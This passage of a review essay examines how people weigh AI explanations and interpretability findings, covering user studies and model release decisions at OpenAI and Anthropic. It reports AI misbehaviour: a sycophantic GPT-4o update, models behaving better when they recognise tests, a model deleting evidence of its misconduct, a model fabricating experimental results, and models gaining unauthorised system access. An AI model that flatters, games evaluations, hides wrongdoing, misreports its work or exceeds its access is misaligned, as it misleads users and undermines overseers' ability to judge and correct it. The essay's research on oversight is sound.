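Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the two models differed. Of the 12 people who saw oracle maps, 5 (41.7%) mentioned the weaker model's main fault, mistaking cars and other vehicles for buses or trains. Only 1 of the 6 people without explanations (16.7%) did so. Yet the oracle users were not clearly better at choosing between the models.

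This contrast is suggestive, but the evidence that the oracle helped people describe the fault is weak too. If the oracle made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise about 31% of the time. The 12 people also include those who saw the oracle only with the examples. Together, the two oracle groups correctly identified the better model 73.9% of the time.

Someone could describe the fault and still choose badly, because only 3 of the 12 photographs in the questions showed a car or similar vehicle without a bus or train, so knowing about the fault didn't directly answer most of them. For the deployment questions, people also had to work out how the fault affected the kind of mistake the company wanted to avoid. Im and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the problem with cars but didn't consider it important.

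One participant worked out much of the oracle's code. When the weaker model's map highlighted a car, they guessed that the other model was right. But for the deployment questions, they ignored the maps and used the models' predictions. That was reasonable, because the examples showed directly how often each model was wrong.

The blurring task shows the gap more clearly. In the examples, blurring never made the model detect a bus or train it hadn't detected before. Five of the six people given no explanations described this pattern. If the model initially detected nothing in about half of the test photographs, as the balance of the set suggests, someone who applied the pattern and guessed on the rest would get about 75% right. This group got only 56.9%. Its members either didn't apply what they had noticed or did worse than guessing on the other photographs.

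Explanations may also have distracted people from this pattern. Only 4 of the 12 oracle users and 3 of the 24 people with real saliency maps mentioned it. The others may have noticed it but written about the maps instead. Still, an interpretability report could similarly distract an overseer from something obvious in the model's behaviour.

### Misunderstanding the oracle

The oracle's rules were simple, but participants interpreted its maps in very different ways. One thought the better model looked for "long horizontal smears", and another thought the weaker model used "things that have smooth lines". These two misunderstood what the highlights meant, rather than understanding the evidence and giving it too little weight.

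Participants seem to have had to work out the rules from the examples. If researchers explained the rules to one group and its members still often chose the wrong model, misunderstanding would be a much less likely reason for their choices.

### Predicting an AI's answer and making a decision

Researchers often test explanations by asking people to predict what a model will do. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether success at this task predicts success at real decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

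In one experiment, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content, then predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people predicted the AI's answer equally well, getting 64% right, whether the explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients. But when people made their own decisions and the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. A designer who relied on the prediction test would miss this difference.

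People's opinions were misleading too. Those who made real decisions generally preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients, even though the other AI's explanations made its errors easier to catch. Those who only predicted the AI's answers preferred the other AI. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can decide how fatty a meal looks without doing so. In a small follow-up, 11 people talked through their reasoning while making decisions, and their preferences were closer to those of the people who had predicted the AI's answers. Talking may have made them pay more attention, which is also the aim of prompts to think before answering.

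The results show that a test of prediction can miss a difference that matters for decisions. An interpretability team could miss such a difference if it checked that overseers can use a report to predict a model's behaviour, then assumed that they would use it when deciding whether to release the model. The results don't show that individuals who were good at predicting the AI were bad at deciding, because different people took part in the two main experiments.

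The experiment is less informative about perfect evidence, because the kind of explanation made a clear difference only when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, people still gave the wrong answer about one time in five with either kind of explanation.

### How much an ideal user could gain

Before blaming people for ignoring an explanation, researchers need to know how much it could have helped them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to calculate this. They define the possible states of the world, how likely each is, the available actions and the payoff from each action in each state. They compare people with an ideal user who knows how the available information relates to the true state and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

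Suppose half of all models are unsafe, and an overseer is scored on the percentage of models they correctly release or block. With no information about individual models, the best expected score is 50%. If an ideal user of all the evidence would score 90%, the evidence can raise an overseer's score above that baseline by at most 40 percentage points.

Suppose overseers score 60% without an interpretability report, and an ideal user of the report would score 90%. If the report raises the overseers' score to 65%, they have gained only a sixth of the possible improvement. But if an ideal user could have scored only 61%, we could infer little about the overseers from the report's failure to help.

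Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse two earlier studies. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the value that an ideal user could have extracted from the available information, which implies that an ideal user could have improved on them by roughly 40 percentage points. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 points.

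However, highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so people may have benefited from something other than the information in the highlights. An improvement after seeing an explanation doesn't prove that people understood it.

In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The calculations showed that almost none of the explanations contained useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, so these people hadn't ignored valuable explanations.

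In the oracle experiment, the same approach suggests that people who saw the oracle throughout gained about 8 of a possible 32 points, or a quarter, if an ideal user could have answered every question about the two models correctly. Unlike the ideal user, the participants apparently didn't know what the maps meant, so the shortfall combines misunderstanding with any failure to use what they understood. The small sample also makes the figure of a quarter very uncertain.

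Guo and colleagues also prove that if a model's input and output completely determine an explanation, the explanation adds nothing for an ideal user who already has both. On this view, explanations help people because people can't extract all the information themselves. The result wouldn't apply to an overseer who has to distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one that gives the same answers. The two models could differ internally, so evidence from their internals could help even an ideal user.

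### Findings from inside a language model

Guo and colleagues' interpretability example involved such a choice. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to tell which model had produced a piece of text, using the text and descriptions of up to five features from a sparse autoencoder.

Three features contained almost all the information an ideal user needed, but the decision-maker left much of it unused. In the test, three features improved accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five improved it by 4.

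That decision-maker was an AI model, Qwen3-14B, which the researchers used to simulate human decisions, so the result doesn't show what people would do. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents that search for hidden behaviours in 56 specially trained models. These agents can fail to use relevant evidence that their tools find, but human overseers might make different mistakes.

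In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a diagram of its personality as predicted from the language model's activations, including how honest, toxic or sycophantic (inclined to flatter) it would be.

To score empathy, for example, the researchers recorded the model's activations while it gave empathetic and unempathetic answers. They used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer as a direction associated with empathy. They then measured how far the activations from a participant's instructions pointed in that direction. The scores matched the intended level of a trait well for empathy and toxicity, but poorly for making things up.

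Participants had something to learn from the diagram, because their predictions before seeing it differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the activations suggested.

Yet people who saw the diagram wrote about as many versions of their instructions as those who didn't (an average of 1.64 compared with 1.58), and their final chatbots had similar scores. Those who saw the diagram rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and trusted their chatbots slightly more than the others did (5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13), although the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups.

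One participant had asked for truth and honesty and saw from the diagram that the chatbot wasn't prioritising them. The chatbot then gave false information. An overseer could likewise see a correct warning before release and recognise its importance only after something goes wrong.

Still, the unchanged designs don't prove that people ignored the scores. Most participants were happy with their chatbots and may have seen no reason to revise them. Karny and colleagues also suggest that the task may have been too easy for the diagram to make a difference. The scores were imperfect, and participants were designing a chatbot for a short conversation rather than deciding whether to release a model to the public.

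No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured release decisions. Some studies collected only subjective ratings, including the user study in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which describes a tool that explains analyses of a language model's components. Such ratings can be misleading, since Buçinca's results show that people can prefer explanations that lead to worse decisions.

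Orgad and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which interpretability research is useful in practice if it leads people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made. This is difficult to test with human auditors because, as *AuditBench* notes, few are available and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Its collection of models with known hidden behaviours could make such a test easier. Researchers could show two groups of overseers the same model, give only one group a correct finding about it, and ask both whether they would release the model.

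## Competition judges and medical students given AI explanations

The people who saw oracle maps or personality diagrams seemed to gain little from them. By contrast, people can trust written explanations more than they should. If overseers usually do the same, a persuasive but mistaken report could be more dangerous than a correct one that nobody acts on.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a real competition. MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social start-ups, screens out about half of its applications before outside judges see them. The researchers randomly selected 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge and asked 228 people to pass or reject them. Of these, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were mostly students without that experience.

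Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI advice, a bare recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 on each of five criteria, and the same recommendation with a written rationale. They could always read the full application, but a timer gave them two and a half minutes for each one.

GPT-4 recommended passing 42% of the applications, while screeners without AI advice passed 68%. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched its recommendations.

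| What GPT-4 recommended | No AI advice | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation itself. The rationale mattered when GPT-4 rejected an application on a subjective criterion, such as whether it was worth a judge's time. People without AI advice rejected 24% of those applications. A recommendation alone raised this by 20 percentage points, and a recommendation with a rationale raised it by 32. For objective criteria, such as whether the applicant had built a prototype, the rationale made no clear difference. Experts were swayed about as much as non-experts.

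Without AI advice, 76% of decisions on the subjective rejections went against GPT-4. If nobody moved away from the AI's view, the bare recommendation reversed about a quarter of those decisions and the rationale reversed about two fifths. Even with a persuasive rationale, most people who would have disagreed with GPT-4 still did.

### Whether the screeners chose better

Following GPT-4 more often improved screeners' decisions only if GPT-4 was right. Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with outside judges' ratings and found that screeners given recommendations without rationales chose better applications than those given rationales or no AI advice. In a later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both groups with AI advice did better than the group without it, but adding rationales still brought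 no improvement over recommendations alone.

The rationales also led people to reject more applications that an expert panel would have advanced, according to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026). The panel had four members (Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*), so these "errors" are disagreements with four people's opinions, and nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded.

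The screeners' mouse clicks suggest that rationales don't always discourage checking. When GPT-4 rejected an application on objective grounds and gave its reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. A claim that there is no prototype, for example, gives a screener something to look for. But screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support for their own view.

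For an overseer, rejecting an application is like holding back a model. A persuasive false alarm would delay a safe model, which is usually less serious than releasing a dangerous one. Persuasive false reassurance is therefore more worrying, but the competition provides little evidence about it. When GPT-4 recommended passing, adding its rationale didn't increase agreement, but people who saw only the recommendation already agreed with 88% of those verdicts, which left little room for an increase. Overseers also have more time than the judges' two and a half minutes.

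### Explanations of right and wrong diagnoses

Medical cases with known answers allow a cleaner test. For *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years and gave each 15 cases. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. They earned more when they put more points on the right diagnosis.

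Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw an explanation, such as a list of the symptoms that supported the recommended diagnosis. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. When it was right, students put an average of 87.4% on the correct diagnosis without an explanation and 93.7% with one. When it was wrong, they put an average of 14.3% on the correct diagnosis without an explanation and 9.4% with one.

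The effects were much larger than average among students who disagreed with the AI. Those who first chose the wrong diagnosis and then received correct advice had initially given the correct diagnosis a probability of about 8%. This rose to 75% after advice without an explanation and 88% after advice with one. They moved at least 70% of the way from their first estimate to certainty, far more than people move towards a stranger's estimate in most advice experiments.

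Students who first chose the right diagnosis put about 80% on it before they received wrong advice. The wrong advice lowered this to 36% when it came without an explanation and to 21% when it came with one.

### How accurate the AI must be

Whether explanations help on balance depends on how often the AI is right. Let a be the share of cases in which it is right. Explanations help overall if

a × gain when right > (1 − a) × loss when wrong,

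which means that the AI's accuracy must be greater than

loss / (gain + loss).

Khanna and colleagues give three slightly different sets of figures for the gain and loss. The last column uses the AI's actual accuracy of 73.4%.

| Figures used | Gain when the AI is right | Loss when the AI is wrong | Break-even accuracy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 4.3 points | 4.6 points | 52% | 1.9 points |
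| Comparison of averages | 6.3 points | 4.9 points | 44% | 3.3 points |
| Estimates in the main text | 6.0 points | 4.4 points | 42% | 3.2 points |

GPT-4o was accurate enough, by any of these figures, for its explanations to help on average. The estimates are imprecise, but even at the least favourable ends of the main text's 95% confidence intervals, the break-even point would be about 70%.

The effect of explanations varied with the students' skill. Among the quarter with the most accurate first answers, explanations added 4.2 points when the AI was right and subtracted 10.0 when it was wrong, so the AI had to be right 70% of the time for them to benefit. For the least accurate quarter, the figures were 5.2 and 2.6, so the AI had to be right only 33% of the time. Skilled students lost more from wrong advice, and the same should be true of skilled overseers.

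The calculation also treats a point gained and a point lost as equally important. Suppose instead that a point lost to wrong advice matters nine times as much as a point gained from right advice, because the wrong advice tends to be false reassurance about a dangerous model. The AI would then have to be right 87% to 91% of the time, depending on the set of figures used.

Perfect evidence corresponds to an accuracy of 100%, where explanations can only help. The break-even figures assume that people respond the same way to every AI, but people might learn to distrust one that often failed.

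### Too much trust before any explanation

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' changes of mind under Bayes' rule. Their figures average about 82% across all cases without explanations and 86% with them, while the AI's true accuracy was about 73%. The students trusted the AI too much even without explanations, and explanations made them trust it more.

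Suppose a student gives a diagnosis a 10% chance and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four diagnoses, the student should raise that to 55%. A student who treated the AI as 82% accurate would raise it to 67%, and one who treated it as 86% accurate would raise it to 73%.

As with the two overseers who released the same model, the students' answers alone can't show whether they reasoned badly or held a mistaken belief about GPT-4o. But Khanna and colleagues found that students underestimated how much explained advice would persuade them, so overseers who feel sure a well-written report won't sway them may be wrong.

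Telling students how uncertain the AI was did not solve the problem. Some students saw a single diagnosis and others saw probabilities for several. When the AI gave wrong advice without an explanation, 18.2% of those who saw probabilities chose the correct diagnosis, compared with 10.4% of those who saw a single diagnosis. Adding an explanation cut these figures to 11.6% and 7.3%, respectively. The difference between the two formats is uncertain, but it suggests that a confident explanation can lead people to give less weight to a cautious probability beside it.

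The radiologists in the earlier experiment had the opposite problem: they gave an AI too little weight. This could be because they were qualified doctors rather than students, or because they saw probabilities without reasons, while many of the students saw reasons in fluent prose.

### The same people make both errors

The same people can both underrely and overrely on AI advice in the same task. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people with some experience of buying used cars judged whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them and was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts.

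Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two thirds of the overrides were mistakes.

That proportion is slightly better than chance. Three quarters of the advice was correct, so someone who overrode it at random would be mistaken in three quarters of their overrides. The participants rejected 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much.

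They accepted 61% of the wrong advice and rejected more than a quarter of the correct advice.

Participants' scores varied no more than chance would explain, so most of them probably followed the AI in some cases where it was wrong and rejected it in some where it was right. A mix of people who always followed the AI and people who always rejected it could have produced the same group average, but their scores would have been very uneven, with the first group right about 75% of the time and the second about 25%.

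Explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and did not clearly change how often people caught the AI's mistakes. Participants gave more right answers because the AI was usually right. Depending on what they saw, they were right 62% to 67% of the time, less often than the AI, so every group would have done better by accepting all its advice. If the AI had been less reliable than its users, the same increase in acceptance would have produced more wrong answers.

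The explanations in these experiments were meant to match the advice. An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier research in which imperfect explanations misled people. Counting correct decisions would miss some of the harm. For example, a report might correctly warn an overseer that a model is unsafe but blame the wrong feature. The overseer rightly blocks the release, and the developers remove that feature and resubmit the model with a reassuring explanation of the fix, but the real fault remains.

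### Agreement that proves nothing

Some of the car buyers also saw two intermediate assessments, one from the photographs and one from the written specifications. The researchers chose the advertisements so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

People still treated agreement as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised the acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but people overrode only 25.0% of the wrong advice, down from 37.5%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

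Agreement between methods is often informative, so it was reasonable for participants to notice it. Their mistake was to give it weight without knowing whether the two assessments could fail together. Both came from the same language model, so participants risked counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did. An overseer could make the same mistake with three interpretability tools that all use the same activations.

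The lack of response to disagreement is more troubling for release decisions, because an overseer may see a probe flag a model while behavioural tests show no problems, and ignore the conflict. The experiment can't show whether people would use disagreement that did predict errors, because the researchers had removed that connection. But displaying the disagreement alone didn't make participants more careful.

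### Reading the explanation instead of the evidence

An explanation can take attention away from the thing it is supposed to help people check. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) measured this with eye tracking while participants considered an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. When the AI gave explanations, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. Their acceptance of the advice and their confidence in their decisions didn't change significantly.

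Because the study measured reading, checking and acceptance separately, it shows that people can make about the same decisions while doing less of the checking that would catch a mistake. A count of accepted advice would not show this. The explanations also failed for three participants, who never noticed them.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* offers a similar reason for its results. Its explanations described how the AI had reached its advice but gave participants no new evidence about the car. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with individual decisions mainly when people can use them to verify the answer. For example, "the mileage is high for this price" helps a buyer only if they can compare similar cars. Otherwise, it just gives them another reason to agree.

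*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive an AI's written explanations were. The explanations made people follow the AI's predictions somewhat more often, but they didn't make people substantially more accurate than seeing the predictions alone, no matter how persuasive they were. Early evidence suggested that the more persuasive explanations could make decisions worse.

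### Which error is the larger danger

One reason to worry more about overreliance is that the car buyers accepted 61% of wrong advice but rejected only 28% of correct advice. The medical students trusted the AI too much even when it gave no reasons, and reasons made the students who had been right do worse. Language models can also easily produce a plausible explanation for almost any conclusion, while a person still has to spend time checking it.

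But a high error rate on wrong advice matters less if wrong advice is rare. In the car experiment, people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and accepted wrong advice in 15.3%, so underreliance caused more mistakes than overreliance. If people rejected correct advice and accepted wrong advice at the same rates with a less accurate AI, the two kinds of error would be equally common when the AI was right 69% of the time. Below that accuracy, overreliance would cause more mistakes.

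If an interpretability tool were nearly always right, underreliance would therefore be the more frequent error, even among people who trust bad advice too much. Overreliance could still be the more serious error. A company may recover from delaying a safe model by a month, but it may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous one. It therefore matters most whether a wrong report clears a dangerous model or flags a safe one. An overseer who believes a false all-clear will release a dangerous model, as will one who ignores a correct warning.

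Incentives can lead people to avoid AI explanations deliberately. In experiments reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as a lender that used an AI to predict which borrowers would default. Explanations could reveal that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, and participants who saw this were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were presented as purely financial.

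In another of Chan's experiments, participants undervalued explanations even when they added to what participants knew and improved their decisions. An overseer at a company that wants to release a model might likewise welcome a test score but leave an inconvenient analysis of the model's internals unread. Making that analysis more convincing would not help if overseers don't ask for it.

### A fluent rationale and a technical finding

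The difference between written rationales and interpretability findings may explain why people can trust the first too much and the second too little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation that people easily confuse: faithfulness to the model, usefulness to the reader, and plausibility, which means only that the explanation makes sense to people.

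GPT-4's rationales in the innovation competition were plausible, but Lane and colleagues stress that these rationales did not reveal the model's internal workings. GPT-4 produced them as it produces any text, by predicting likely words. A screener who found a rationale sensible had learned that GPT-4 could make a reasonable case for rejection, but it could perhaps have made a reasonable case for acceptance too.

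A probe's score, by contrast, may correctly detect that a model is being deceptive but gives the overseer no explanation to follow. If people judge evidence by how well they can follow it, they will overrate the rationale and underrate the probe.

None of these experiments compared the two directly, and the pattern has exceptions. People sometimes prefer an algorithm's bare estimate to a person's, and a technical-looking display can impress people who don't understand it. Still, the contrast fits the competition results, where the rationale most clearly affected subjective judgments that screeners could not easily check.

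Language models are good at turning technical findings into readable prose, but this remedy makes a finding more persuasive whether or not it is correct. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) note that language models can rewrite technical explanations so that they score highly for plausibility and coherence. But in their title they call the results "trust heuristics rather than decision aids".

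Suppose a probe is right about 90% of the models it flags, and a fluent report raises the share of the probe's warnings that overseers act on from 40% to 80%. Out of 100 warnings, they will act on 72 correct ones instead of 36, and on 8 false alarms instead of 4. That is probably an improvement. If the probe is right about only 30% of the models it flags, the same report leads overseers to act on 12 more correct warnings and 28 more false alarms. The overseers would be equally persuaded in both cases, because they can't tell from the prose which probe they have.

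Before using its reports, an interpretability team could test whether fluent prose helps overseers judge findings or only persuades them. The team would give overseers a mix of correct and deliberately mistaken findings, some as bare results and some as fluent prose, and record how often they act on each kind. If the prose raises the rates for correct and mistaken findings by the same amount, it is making the reports more persuasive without helping overseers judge them.

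## Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of what they knew before releasing particular models. They wrote these accounts for the public, so they may have left out internal disagreements. But the accounts show what kinds of competing evidence the companies had to weigh, and at Anthropic some of it came from studying the model's internals.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

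On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the update passed review.

OpenAI ran automated tests of each new version's personality and its skill at tasks such as maths and coding. Experienced staff also talked to it at length to see whether anything seemed wrong. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered the harm that malicious users could do. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and looking at their ratings and usage.

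The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

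OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough to hold back an update that had done well everywhere else. It launched the update because users liked it. The problem was clear by Sunday, two days after the rollout ended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The testers' warnings were impressions, not interpretability evidence, so the case can't show how OpenAI would have treated a correct finding about the model's internals. But like the testers who judged image classifiers mainly by their labels, OpenAI trusted good visible results over a warning that was harder to interpret. A probe's score would have been a number, but it too would have conflicted with every other result.

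The good results were also less independent than they looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests measure the same kind of ratings. A model trained to get good ratings should do well on such a test, whether or not it has become more useful. Anyone who treated the A/B test as independent confirmation was partly counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did.

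OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call", but with the benefit of hindsight. How much the testers' unease should have counted depends on how often such unease was a false alarm, and the same is true of an interpretability tool's flags. OpenAI doesn't give the false alarm rate, and it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, too few to estimate the rate well.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to add tests for sycophancy. The commitment to block launches could cover interpretability findings, but OpenAI doesn't mention them.

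### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic does discuss evidence from model internals in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, gives a detailed example. The model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic wanted to know whether it behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

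The researchers chose 14 activation patterns that might support this recognition, such as a feature for "fake or suspicious content". They then suppressed each pattern, reran the tests, and counted how often the model took misaligned actions, such as destroying evidence of its own misconduct.

| Test | How often the model normally said it was in a test | Misaligned actions normally | Highest rate with a pattern suppressed |
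|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting situations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first test, suppressing most of the patterns had a smaller effect or none. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that would expose its misconduct, but it deleted them with one pattern suppressed.

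Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. It treated this mainly as a reason to make the tests more realistic, and released the model.

The company had reasons to think the model was still safe enough. The model behaved broadly the same in trials by staff and outside users as it did in tests. Even with the patterns suppressed, it did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the tempting situations and over 40% of the sabotage tests. The first comparison is weak, because the new model's 8–9% differs from 11% by only two or three prompts out of 100. The second is much stronger. But neither comparison shows that the new model was safe, because both measure it only against an older model.

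The finding clearly affected what Anthropic recommended. The company called for more realistic tests and said developers should routinely examine a model's internals before release. In discussing the finding, Anthropic doesn't mention a delay or retraining, or say whether anyone argued for either. It also began to filter implausible scenarios out of its automated audit, but the model's own remarks about being tested were enough reason to do that on their own.

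Anthropic adds that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to predict its behaviour in real use. If so, an overseer could accept all the researchers' findings and still reasonably think that they don't settle how the model will behave once it is released.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the simulation it never ran

Anthropic continued to examine its models' internals in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes sections on the model covering up wrongdoing and on its unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic released the model only to partners in defensive cybersecurity, which suggests that the model's hacking ability mattered more to that decision than these findings. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, appeared to largely distinguish tests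 from real use. It called the effects on behaviour "modest" and said the trend deserved close attention.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, reports more troubling findings. Researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in plain sentences, to look for differences between what the model wrote and what it represented internally.

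In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and proposed two strategies. It reported that one had won decisively in its "runs", although it could not run code. At that point, the tool described the text as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". In other cases, the tool indicated that the model knew it was breaking a rule while it described the action as routine, or that it had decided on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it.

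Anthropic said these problems were similar to those in earlier models and that none raised significant concerns about misalignment. Neither the card's summary nor its section on these findings mentions changing the model's training or release because of them.

In the same card, Anthropic does raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, three of which the company had disclosed in July. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

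Anthropic therefore changed its official rating in response to models' behavior rather than evidence from inside them. This doesn't prove that it gave the internal evidence too little weight, because breaking into a real system is more serious than inventing a result for a browser game. The internal findings also came from an early version of the model, and mostly from conversations that monitoring had already flagged, so they are weak evidence of how often the released version would do such things.

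Similarity to earlier models is a weaker reason for reassurance, because a fault that persists from one model to the next can still be harmful. If overseers compare each model only with the last one, they may never find a good moment to object. Even the behavioural incidents changed only the rating, and Anthropic still released the model.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and a score without an effect

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced the next version of each model. In Anthropic's audit, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed conversations, and a judge scored how far the model internally treated each one as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that treating the conversation as a test seemed to shape a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of conversations, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

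cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. An overseer needs to know the direction of the effect as well as its size. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results make it look too safe. If it merely plays along with what it takes to be fiction, they could make it look too dangerous.

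The published record doesn't show how much the 43% affected the release decision. Even experienced outside readers find Anthropic's judgments hard to reconstruct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that its decisions about risk categories are "a function of vibes", although he thinks they are usually good and tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is still low.

Orgad and colleagues suggest judging interpretability findings like these by how precisely they specify an action and how well researchers have tested whether the action helps. They cite a 2025 Anthropic safety audit as work that does well on both. By this standard, advice to make tests more realistic is more useful than a promise to watch a trend. They also recommend stating who should act on a finding. Overseers can easily acknowledge a score and then set it aside if it comes with no proposed action and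 no named person to take it.

### Whether evidence has to be behavioural

In April 2025, Greenblatt predicted in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that evidence from model internals would have limited influence on strong and expensive responses, such as withdrawing a model from use. These responses require many people to agree that the model is dangerous.

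Greenblatt imagines a tool that accurately reports what a model expects to happen. Its output indicates that an action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would cause harm, even after someone explains it. Greenblatt doubts that this output would persuade the people who matter, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the tool. He has the same doubt about a deception probe that responds more strongly when researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape. He thinks the evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, and even that may not be enough.

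This is a forecast, and Greenblatt offers no data on how overseers respond. He also allows that some people inside a company might accept internal evidence and adjust their precautions, as long as this didn't make safety much more burdensome. If he is right, internal findings would influence tests and monitoring more than releases. Anthropic's cards fit this pattern, but they would also fit it if none of the findings had been serious enough to stop a release.

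One reader replied that interpretability researchers should take the essay as a challenge to communicate better, so that the relevant people understand why a suspicious probe result is alarming. Tools that describe activations in plain sentences have since made such findings much easier to read, but not easier to check. An outsider can understand the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary" and still be unable to tell whether it matches the activations.

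The outsider can check the rest of that example, because the conversation shows that the model claimed to have run a simulation when it had no tools to do so. The internal evidence indicates that this was probably not an honest mistake. Greenblatt accepts using internals this way, to help people decide between interpretations of something the model visibly did.

Behavioural evidence can also be hard to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, partly because the results depend on Anthropic's own testing frameworks. Outsiders therefore have to take these results on trust, much as they would a probe's score.

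### Using internal evidence to find behaviour

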